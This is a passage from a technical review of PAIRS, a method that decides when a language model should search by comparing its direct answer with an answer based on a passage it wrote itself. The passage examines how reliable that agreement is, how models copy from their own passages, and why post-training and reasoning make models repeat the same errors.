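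P(right | agree) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)c).

For PAIRS, π is 0.21, s is 0.585 and c is 0.154, so the formula gives 0.123 / (0.123 + 0.122), or 50%. It has to give 50%, because s and c were calculated from that figure. The formula is more useful for seeing what would happen with a different model or set of questions. The table keeps s at 0.585 and varies π and c.

| Right from memory (π) | c = 0.05 | c = 0.154 | c = 0.30 |
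|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.21 | 76% | 50% | 34% |
| 0.40 | 89% | 72% | 57% |
| 0.68 | 96% | 89% | 81% |

The check can therefore be nearly worthless or quite reliable, depending on how often the model's direct answers are right. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate (π) is about 0.10 on SQuAD and 0.40 on TriviaQA. Agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by s/c, which is 3.8 for PAIRS. This raises odds of roughly one to four to even, and odds of two to one to almost eight to one.

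The value of c matters just as much. If wrong answers agree as often as right ones, s/c is 1 and agreement doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, however consistent the model is. Anything that makes wrong answers more likely to match raises c, such as a question with few possible answers, a loose test for whether answers match, or a model that repeats its mistakes.

The table can't predict the result on a new dataset, because s and c change along with π. If s and c had been the same on every dataset, the two answers would have agreed on about 20% of the SQuAD questions and 25% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, but they agreed on 13.7% and 30.9%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a c of about 0.23 with the same s would explain the difference, and an agreed answer would then have only a 41% chance of being right.

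### Newer and larger models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a small model when it came out in 2024, and no other group appears to have published a test of PAIRS on a newer model. *Decide Then Retrieve*, by Chen and colleagues, is the closest to a follow-up. It doesn't compare its token-probability trigger with the agreement check, but it does add a model with 72 billion parameters. On five question sets, the larger model's average EM from memory was 31.87, and ordinary retrieval raised this by 7.0 points, compared with 13.0 points for the small model. On WebQuestions, ordinary retrieval lowered the larger model's EM from 25.39 to 22.93. Skipping a search should therefore reduce a larger model's EM less, even if the check itself works no better.

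Other tests suggest what π would be today. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports EM without retrieval on 3,869 questions as 36.65 for a DeepSeek model and 18.58 for Qwen3-32B, so a newer model doesn't always answer more questions correctly. The strongest models do answer more correctly. *All evaluations*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists a best accuracy of 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, on a test of factual recall across many fields. With this π and the s and c of PAIRS, an agreed answer would be right 89% of the time, but there is no reason to expect a frontier model to have the same s and c as a 7-billion-parameter model.

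The closest published test on newer models suggests that s rises with size. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-hop questions without retrieval. Each model answered directly and then again using a list of sub-questions, such as which countries founded the European Union, what their capitals are, and which capital lies furthest north. In one version the model answered the whole list in a single reply. In another it received the sub-questions one at a time, with its earlier answers filled in. A language model judged whether the final answer matched the direct one, and if it didn't, the system replied "I don't know".

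Unlike the self-written passage in PAIRS, which can go wrong from its first sentence, every list of sub-questions was checked by hand by the researchers, which gave the model a sound plan for its second answer. The sub-questions supplied no facts, but they helped the weaker models. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 31.7% of the questions in one set without the list and 58.5% with the full list. For GPT-5.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, the lists made little difference on most sets and sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5.1 was already right on 73.7% of the HotpotQA questions and 53.9% of those in MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set.

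To measure how informative agreement was, Madhwal and colleagues divided the number of right direct answers that passed the comparison by the number that failed it, which is s/(1 − s) in the notation above. This ratio was often near or below 1 (s near or below 0.5) for models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly between 2 and 10 (s of 0.67 to 0.91) for models of 30 to 70 billion, and above 50 (s above 0.98) in some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reconstructed ratio for PAIRS is 1.4, which fits the pattern for a small model. With a frontier model, a far smaller share of right direct answers would therefore lead to an unnecessary search.

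However, the ratio leaves out wrong answers. A model that always repeated itself would have an infinite ratio, but its agreement wouldn't indicate whether an answer was correct. Madhwal and colleagues also report that disagreement detected errors better than standard uncertainty measures did, by both F1 and AUROC, so c can't have risen as fast as s in their tests. Even among the most accurate models, agreement reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue.

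Results with a different kind of agreement are less encouraging. In an audit reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), participants in a graduate computer science course asked a model each question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, only slightly above GPT-4.1's 48% accuracy across all cases. Working backwards through the formula gives an s of about 0.83 and a c of about 0.71.

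The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step before answering. It was right in 58% of all cases and in 72% of those with strong agreement, which gives an s of about 0.73 and a c of about 0.39. These values of c are probably too high for a system like PAIRS, because Ding didn't use self-written passages and wrong answers coincide more easily with only four options than on open questions. But GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the smaller model did, without being right more often, which gives it a higher c.

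## How the self-written passage shapes the second answer

Agreement between two answers is stronger evidence that they are right when the answers are independent. In the agreement check, they are only partly independent. The model writes the passage without access to its direct answer, but the same weights produce both answers and the passage. The value of a match therefore depends on whether the second answer is a fresh attempt to recall the fact or is simply read from the passage.

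### Passages written to improve answers

Self-written passages date from 2022, when two groups of researchers used them to improve answers rather than test them. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, write a background document for each question and then answer from it. The PAIRS prompt gives almost the same instruction. Answering from the document instead of directly raised EM from 20.9 to 28.0 on Natural Questions (NaturalQA in PAIRS), from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQuestions and from 57.5 to 59.0 on TriviaQA. The model had no new information, so the gain came from knowledge it already had but did not use when it answered directly.

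Yu and colleagues attribute this to training, which consists mostly of continuing documents and so is closer to writing a background document than to answering a bare question. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. Hardly any textbook states that the tenth decimal is 5, but many print 3.1415926535, so a student who writes out the digits can count to the answer. The paper calls the written-out text a recitation.

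In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the chance of an answer a to a question q is

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q),

where the sum runs over every document d that the model might write. A system can't write them all, so Yu and colleagues keep only one likely document. PAIRS does the same. The second answer therefore depends on a single passage, and another passage might have led to another answer.

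A single self-written passage helps less reliably than the gains reported in 2022 suggest. Sun and colleagues had each model write 20 passages per question, with some randomness, answer from each one and return the most common answer. On 1,024 TriviaQA questions, UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google, scored 53.42 this way and 48.73 when it answered directly. But in their error analysis, only 45.7% of the individual answers were right, so the gain came from the vote. The pattern was the same for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model (49.02 with the vote, 45.90 directly, 42.6 for individual answers). A second answer from a self-written passage therefore isn't automatically better than the first. These results don't show that a PAIRS passage would lower accuracy, because randomness may have made the individual passages worse than the single most probable passage that PAIRS uses.

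### How closely the second answer follows the passage

The same error analysis gives a first idea of how much the answer depends on the passage. UL2 included the right answer in 41.5% of its passages. It answered correctly 81% of the time when the passage contained the right answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. Some of this gap comes from the questions, since a model that knows a subject will tend to get both the passage and the answer right. Still, Sun and colleagues warn that if a recitation contains the wrong facts, the answering step "will not be able to figure it out".

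Self-written passages are also easy to copy from. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", Yu and colleagues retrieved a passage that mentions that the ancient games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, so the reader has to infer the answer. InstructGPT's own passage begins by turning the question into a statement that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when such a passage is wrong. For each question, they took the top passage from a Wikipedia search and had a model write a passage of about the same length. The model answered from each passage separately. They kept a question only if each answer appeared in the passage it came from and exactly one answer was right. They then gave the model both passages, in random order, and asked again.

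When only the self-written passage led to the right answer, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B scored between 90 and 95 EM, and Llama 2 7B scored 71 and 81 on the two question sets. When only the retrieved passage led to the right answer, all four models scored between 15 and 22, although each had answered all of these questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone. Better retrieval hardly helped, as Llama 2 7B still followed its own wrong passage about 2.7 times as often as the right one when given retrieved passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

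GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B usually followed a passage they had written even when it contradicted their direct answer, which suggests that they don't prefer such passages just because they fit the model's memory. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions where the direct answer, the answer from the self-written passage and the answer from the retrieved passage were all different. The models followed their own passage in 68 to 73% of cases, followed the retrieved one in 13 to 19%, and returned to their direct answer in only 1 to 2%.

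This finding matters most for the agreement check, although the conditions differ somewhat. In PAIRS, the model has no retrieved passage when it gives the second answer. Tan and colleagues also removed every question on which the model's answer did not appear in the passage, which excluded many of the cases in which the model had ignored what it read. A model in PAIRS probably answers from memory more than 1 to 2% of the time, but how much more is unknown.

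Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the preference. First, self-written passages resemble the question more than retrieved ones do. On TriviaQA, word overlap with the question was 0.37 for self-written passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, and the preference was stronger where the difference was larger. Second, self-written passages are complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into chunks that may stop in the middle of an explanation. When the researchers cut the self-written passages short in the same way, GPT-3.5 followed them about three times as often as the retrieved ones on Natural Questions, compared with seven times when they were complete.

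A later test supports the first reason. In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeated the conflict with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When the retrieved passage was right and the self-written one was wrong, the models answered 14 to 19% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to between 66 and 77% after a small rewriting model rephrased the retrieved passages in the style of a self-written one. Style may not explain the whole gain, because the rewriter was trained on rewrites that led a model to the right answer and may also have done some of the work of finding it. Both models tested are also small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

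*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages, then replaced the answers in the paraphrases with false ones. Given a true human passage and their own false paraphrase, the models used the true one 67 to 81% of the time. But a paraphrase keeps the structure of the original, which was not written to answer the question. When the models instead wrote passages from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference (38% and 57%). This test used only 100 passages, all correct.

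*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) supports this. When different versions of a retrieved document kept the same amount of answer-bearing content, whether a language model had written them made almost no difference to accuracy. Models therefore seem to favour text that states an answer in the terms of the question, rather than their own text as such. In the agreement check, the model is prompted to write exactly that kind of text.

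The position of the answer may matter as well. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a wrong answer into worked solutions to school maths problems. The model repeated the wrong answer in 32 to 39% of cases when it came at the end, but never gave that answer when a neutral sentence took its place. The wrong answer had no such effect at the beginning or in the middle. A background passage that ends by restating its answer could have a similar effect, though such passages differ from maths solutions.

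*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models often answer from their own knowledge rather than from a context that contradicts it, and that the effect of such a conflict varies with the task. *When to Trust Context* (2025), which covers six models, reports that they follow a wrong context most when they lack knowledge of the answer and least when that knowledge is strong. This would help the agreement check, because a model would keep its right answer on a well-known fact even after writing a faulty passage, but on an obscure fact it would follow the passage, which may well differ from its first guess.

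A simple model combines the two cases. Suppose the second answer follows the passage with probability f and otherwise repeats the direct answer, and that the passage supports the direct answer with probability m. The two answers then agree with probability

fm + (1 − f).

If f is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the two answers agree on 28% of questions: 18% because the passage supports the direct answer, and 10% because the model overrides the passage. As f approaches 1, the second answer simply restates the passage's claim. A system could then almost skip the second answer and search the passage for the direct answer, except on comparison questions. A passage about Am Rong and Ava DuVernay, for example, names both people regardless of who is older.

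### Comparing a short recall with a long one

If f is high, the agreement check mostly compares recalling a fact in a few words with recalling it in the course of a longer text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied this comparison directly in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They collected 3,000 facts, five on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Half the topics were popular and half were obscure. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered a short question about each fact and a long question that asked for all five facts on a topic.

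Most models got 30 to 50% of the facts right, and nearly all did better on the short questions. For 73 to 78% of the facts, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. The researchers call this alignment, and it includes pairs of different wrong answers, which would fail the agreement check in PAIRS. In one example, the correct answer is 264 to 241 BCE. The answers "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" are aligned because both are wrong, but PAIRS would search because they differ.

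The study can still show how often a right short answer passes the comparison, since two right answers normally match. For example, a model might get 45% of facts right in short form and 38% in long form, with 75% alignment. These figures are illustrative but within the study's range.

| Out of 100 facts | Long answer right | Long answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer right | 29 | 16 | 45 |
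| Short answer wrong | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 45 right short answers, 29 are also right in long form, so s is 0.64. The estimate for PAIRS was 0.585, so a check comparing short recall with long recall would lose right answers at about the same rate as PAIRS. The value of c could range from 0 to 0.84, depending on how many of the 46 pairs of wrong answers are identical. Without that number, alignment can't predict whether an agreed answer is true.

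Obaid ul Islam and colleagues subtract the share of facts with two wrong answers from the share with two right ones. The result is negative for every model (−0.01 to −0.51), which they read as evidence of systematic failure. However, this difference always equals the accuracy of the short answers plus that of the long answers minus 1, so a negative value only shows that the two accuracies average less than 50%. The alignment rate is more informative, because 75% of the facts in the table are aligned, whereas only about 51% would be if the two answers were independent.

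The models also became less accurate as the long answer went on, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Accuracy rose to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. These figures don't separate two possible causes. One error may lead to the next, as when a passage puts a town on the wrong river and then describes the wrong valley, or the model may know little about the topic and get several facts wrong anyway.

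The researchers then switched off components one at a time in four small Qwen models to find which ones each answer depended on. The short and long versions shared more components when both answers were right (an average overlap of 0.316) than when only one was right (0.272). The difference is small, but it suggests that right answers that agree are less independent of each other than answers that differ.

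### Confidence after reading a passage

Two experiments suggest that when the two answers differ, a system should search rather than keep the more confident answer.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared answers given with no context, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini create the misleading passages by rewriting the supporting ones to contain plausible errors. Three models, among them Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 15 times in each condition. The share of right answers varied widely from question to question with no context, but was close to zero for many questions with a misleading passage.

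The researchers then looked at questions that a model mostly got right without context and mostly got wrong after a deliberately misleading passage. The model's uncertainty, which they calculated from the scores it gave to possible next tokens, remained low, so it did not indicate that the passage had misled the model. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. It repeated the name with higher token scores than it had given to "Joe Biden" without context. An ordinary self-written passage will usually do less damage than these did.

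Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, isolated the effect of earlier text on confidence by holding the answer fixed. They used two-step questions, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. For the first step, they inserted the right answer, a wrong answer close to it, or a wrong answer far from it. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the second step. They measured the probability the model assigned to this same answer in two prompts, one that included the first step and one that asked only the second question, with the inserted first-step answer filled in.

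Across 1,042 two-step chains, including the first step raised the model's confidence in 63.7% of them. The log-probability per token rose by 0.30 on average, which makes each token about 35% more probable. Including the first step made the model more confident whether or not that step was right, with no reliable difference between right first answers and those furthest from the truth.

This test differs from the agreement check because the earlier text was a single question and answer, and the test excluded second answers that merely copied that text. If anything, copying should make the effect stronger, because a name that has just appeared in the passage is easy to repeat. A system that kept the more confident answer would therefore tend to favour the second one, even when the passage was wrong. PAIRS avoids this problem by dropping both answers and searching.

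### What a passage can reveal that a short answer can't

The second answer largely repeats the self-written passage, and does so with too much confidence. This copying is still useful if the passage is a better attempt at recall than the direct answer, or simply a different one. The model doesn't have to read the passage critically for the check to work, but the passage does have to differ from the direct answer when the direct answer is wrong.

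Tan and colleagues' counts give some idea of how often this happens. The table covers the questions where only one of the two passages led to the right answer, and shows for how many of them the direct answer matched neither passage's answer.

| Model and question set | Self-written passage right | Direct answer matched neither | Self-written passage wrong | Direct answer matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
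| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 1,337 | 500 (37%) | 857 | 457 (53%) |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 2,389 | 524 (22%) | 1,042 | 322 (31%) |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 1,441 | 633 (44%) | 1,336 | 841 (63%) |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 2,982 | 928 (31%) | 2,091 | 1,020 (49%) |

When the self-written passage was right, 22 to 44% of the direct answers differed from it. Most of these differing answers must have been wrong, though a few may have been right answers in another form. The model had recalled a fact while writing a hundred-word passage that it missed when answering in a few words, and comparing the two revealed the error. When the passage was wrong, at least 31 to 63% of the direct answers disagreed with it. The true figure is higher, because the table leaves out direct answers that matched the retrieved passage. The agreement check would have sent every question where the two disagreed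 to search, where the top document contained the right answer.

In all four rows, disagreement was also more common when the passage was wrong, as it should be if disagreement is a useful signal. These are minimum figures for a selected group of questions. However, up to 69% of GPT-3.5's wrong passages on TriviaQA may have supported its direct answer, and in those cases the check would have accepted the error without a search.

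None of this shows that the passage is worth its cost, because the system can get a second answer to compare for less. It could ask the model the question twice without a passage, with some randomness in the choice of tokens or with different wording, and search if the two short answers differ. At the prices and text lengths used earlier, another short answer costs 22.5 units, while the passage and the second answer cost 285, enough for twelve more short answers.

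PAIRS doesn't report this comparison, either with two short answers or with as many as the model could generate using the compute it spends on the passage. The 2022 experiments don't include it either. Sun and colleagues compared one direct answer with a vote over 20 passages, and Yu and colleagues compared one short answer with a whole document followed by an answer.

Comparing several short answers should catch different errors than comparing a short answer with one based on a self-written passage. If a model picks one of five rivers at random when asked which runs through a town, two short answers will differ 80% of the time, so writing a passage would waste tokens. But if the model names the same wrong river in 95% of its short answers, two samples will agree on it about 90% of the time, and thirteen samples will all agree on it about half the time. A passage could still name the right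 river, because describing the town may elicit a fact that the question alone doesn't.

Generating the passage is therefore worth the extra compute only if it helps catch errors that the model repeats in short answers but not in long ones. To find out how common these errors are, researchers would have to run both methods on the same questions with the same model, and compare s and c at equal compute.

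## When both answers are wrong in the same way

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again will not reveal the error. Researchers have measured how often models repeat their mistakes, mostly by asking a model the same question many times. Much of this work concerns self-consistency and semantic entropy, two older methods that share an assumption with the agreement check.

### Methods that expect errors to scatter

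Self-consistency means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. It works when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If its other answers are split evenly among 14 wrong ones, each of those appears only 5% of the time, and a vote over enough samples will nearly always pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer appears 50% of the time, the vote will nearly always pick that one, and a single sample would be right more often.

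The second case is common on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, on 198 graduate-level science problems from GPQA, voting was less likely than a single answer to be right on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose by about 3 and 4 points, respectively, because voting helped a lot on a few problems.

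Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread. The system first groups answers that have the same meaning. In an example from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all belong to one group. In the simplest version, if p_i is the share of samples in group i, the semantic entropy is

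H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five of the ten name one river, three name another and two name a third, the entropy is 1.03. A high value suggests the model is guessing.

The agreement check resembles semantic entropy with only two samples, where the entropy is 0 if the answers match and log 2, about 0.69, if they differ. The main difference is that the check changes the prompt between answers, while semantic entropy samples repeatedly from the same prompt. Both methods assume that wrong answers vary, so a repeated answer is probably right. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) point out that the researchers who applied semantic entropy to hallucinations treated confident errors as a separate problem that the method does not address.

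### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Each model first answered at temperature 0. For every wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent, or scattered, if any sample differed in meaning.

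This definition is strict. If each new sample has a 95% chance of repeating the error, all 15 will repeat it only 46% of the time, so the error will count as scattered the other 54%. A system that asked only once more would accept the same error 95% of the time. The number of consistent errors therefore understates how many errors a comparison of two samples would miss.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. An invented example shows what this means for a system that trusts agreement:

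| Out of 100 questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 75 |
| Scattered errors | 50 | 15 |
| Consistent errors | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors that disagreement catches | 83% | 60% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 80% | 88% |

The table assumes that a model's two answers always agree when they are right or consistently wrong, and never agree when the errors are scattered. Disagreement catches a smaller share of the large model's errors, but the large model's agreed answers are more often right because they include more right answers and the same ten errors. If the number of consistent errors stays the same as models grow, that limits how much more reliable agreement can become, but it doesn't make agreement less reliable.

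Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate errors from right answers. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and scored the methods on each kind of error separately. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
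| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of a consistent error. The researchers computed entropy from ten samples at temperature 0.5, the same temperature they used to select the errors. An error repeated across 15 samples will nearly always be repeated across ten more, so its entropy will be close to 0, the lowest possible value. If every error had an entropy of 0, the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that also had an entropy of 0. If that share were 90%, the AUROC would be 0.45, close to most of the published scores. The few scores above 0.5 must come from errors that varied in the new samples.

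The scores on scattered errors are also high partly because every one of those errors had already produced at least one differing sample. In practice, a system makes both consistent and scattered errors. AUROC is an average over pairs of answers, so the overall score is the average of the two scores, weighted by each type's share of the errors. If 30% of the errors were consistent and the two scores were 0.45 for consistent errors and 0.90 for scattered ones, the overall AUROC would be about 0.77.

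The more informative result comes from asking the model whether its answer is true, because that method doesn't compare samples. Its AUROC was still 0.09 to 0.15 lower on consistent errors than on scattered ones, so consistent errors seem harder to recognise in general, though adding evidence from a second model helped.

### How post-training makes errors repeat

Companies first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. Repeated errors seem to come largely from post-training.

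Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models that answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence matched accuracy well. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. The researchers attribute this to how base models are trained. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would help it predict its training text, so training tends to lower it. Confidence no longer matched accuracy after reinforcement learning, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

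In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure. They called an error confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The post-trained models made roughly 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper's tables contain conflicting counts for some models and conflicting results on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so only the direction and rough size of the effect are safe to use.

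Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were false. For example, one answer named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, and another credited Ian Fleming with *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects.

Post-training also makes models more confident in their right answers. Huang and colleagues tracked this change in one Llama model through three stages: training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with answers that a program can check. Confident errors became more common at every stage. By the end, they were more than ten times as frequent as in the base model, while confident right answers were about four times as frequent. About one in 25 of the base model's confident answers was wrong, compared with one in seven after the final stage, so high confidence became a less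 reliable sign of a right answer.

Huang and colleagues also resampled 1,000 confident errors ten times each, using a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The same false answer persisted in 83 to 87% of cases at temperature 0.5, 68 to 72% at 0.7, and 44 to 50% at 1.0. Whether an error counts as consistent therefore depends on the temperature. A system could expose more errors by raising the temperature, but correct answers would also vary more, causing more unnecessary searches.

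Even at temperature 1.0, the right answer appeared in only 11 to 12% of cases. Most of the new answers were different mistakes. This is a serious problem for voting, which has to find the right answer among the samples, but it matters less for a retrieval trigger, which needs only a disagreement. With errors this stable, though, disagreement is also rare. In a test on another post-trained model, a filter based on agreement among ten samples removed only 6.8% of the confident errors while keeping 97.4% of the right answers.

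Yeom and colleagues measured how post-training and model size together affect the probability a model gives to a wrong first token, which often decides the rest of the answer. They looked at errors where the model had put at least 20% of its probability on a token that could begin the right answer but chose another. In post-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. At temperature 1, two samples would both begin with a given wrong token about 10% of the time if its probability were 0.31, and 32% of the time if it were 0.57. A model that puts more probability on the wrong token is therefore more likely to repeat an error, even if its error rate is no higher.

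Between 16 and 47% of the errors by post-trained models met this 20% threshold, with the highest rates in the largest models. The paper's subtitle overstates this result by describing such models as "knowing the answer". In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer and then went wrong. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model says Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, although the model may have been producing the singer's name from the start. In the remaining cases, a different prompt might bring out the right answer, which is what the agreement check relies on.

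*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format, rather than the training, causes the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models a bare question, without the usual chat markers. Confident errors fell by about half or more, but the models still made roughly 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions, so the format accounts for much of the increase but not all of it.

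One result is more favourable to the agreement check. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. Post-training may therefore make a model's answers vary less when the prompt stays the same and more when it changes. If so, comparing answers to different prompts should catch some errors that resampling misses. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and rewording a question differs from adding a passage.

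### What reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more alike. The main comparison used 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning switched on or off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so only the reasoning could explain a difference. The study also tested four other models and collected 74,944 samples in total, on three sets of maths problems and two of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every problem eight times, and the Qwen3 models did so in each mode.

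The study measures the similarity of wrong answers with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose two of the eight samples are right, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Only 12 is repeated among the wrong answers, so the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

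Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), by between 0.035 and 0.431. With the smaller model, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the index could rise only because the problems the model still gets wrong are ones with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems that produced at least two wrong samples with reasoning and at least two without. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

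The net harm was small because reasoning also removed many errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Voting over eight samples captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness. For the smaller Qwen model, the AUROC for agreement on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other four sets, it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without.

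None of these tasks is simple factual recall. A model can't work out where a minor footballer was born the way it can work out the answer to an equation. Reasoning can still help with recall: Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models need it to retrieve some facts they have stored. It is unknown whether reasoning would also make the remaining wrong names and dates more alike.

The form of the answer also affects how well agreement predicts correctness. In Ding's audit, the correlation between the two was positive for every model and prompt, but it was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA's four-option questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on maths problems whose answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, where two wrong answers are less likely to match.

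Models also get some multiple-choice questions right by luck, and no confidence score can distinguish these lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi gives the example of a Gemma model that got 38.6% of GPQA questions right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, chance accounts for about half of those right answers, and no score based on the model's own output could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is poor, but less so when compared with that ceiling. The GPQA results therefore probably understate how well agreement would work on open questions.

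When a question lists its options, some agreement comes from their position. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. The models' repeated answers had matched partly because they favored a letter, whatever option it labeled. Position could also affect the agreement check on questions such as "Who was born first, A or B?" if a model tends to choose the first name. Swapping the names in the second prompt would test for this.

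Changing the prompt doesn't expose every error, though. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them. This figure is rough because only two or three people ran each question on average, and some of the official answers may be faulty. It still suggests that many repeated errors persist despite ordinary differences in wording.

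The problem also appears in newer models. Ding asked three Claude models 48 of the questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate was 20%. The samples are small, so the difference could be partly chance, but the most consistent model was again not the most accurate.

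Ding found agreement more useful for saving compute. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples than drawing all 50, with no loss of accuracy. PAIRS used agreement similarly, as a sign that a search would gain little.

### Facts that invite the same error twice

Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors arise from common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but they did not test this. Other work points to further causes, and each affects the two answers of the agreement check somewhat differently.

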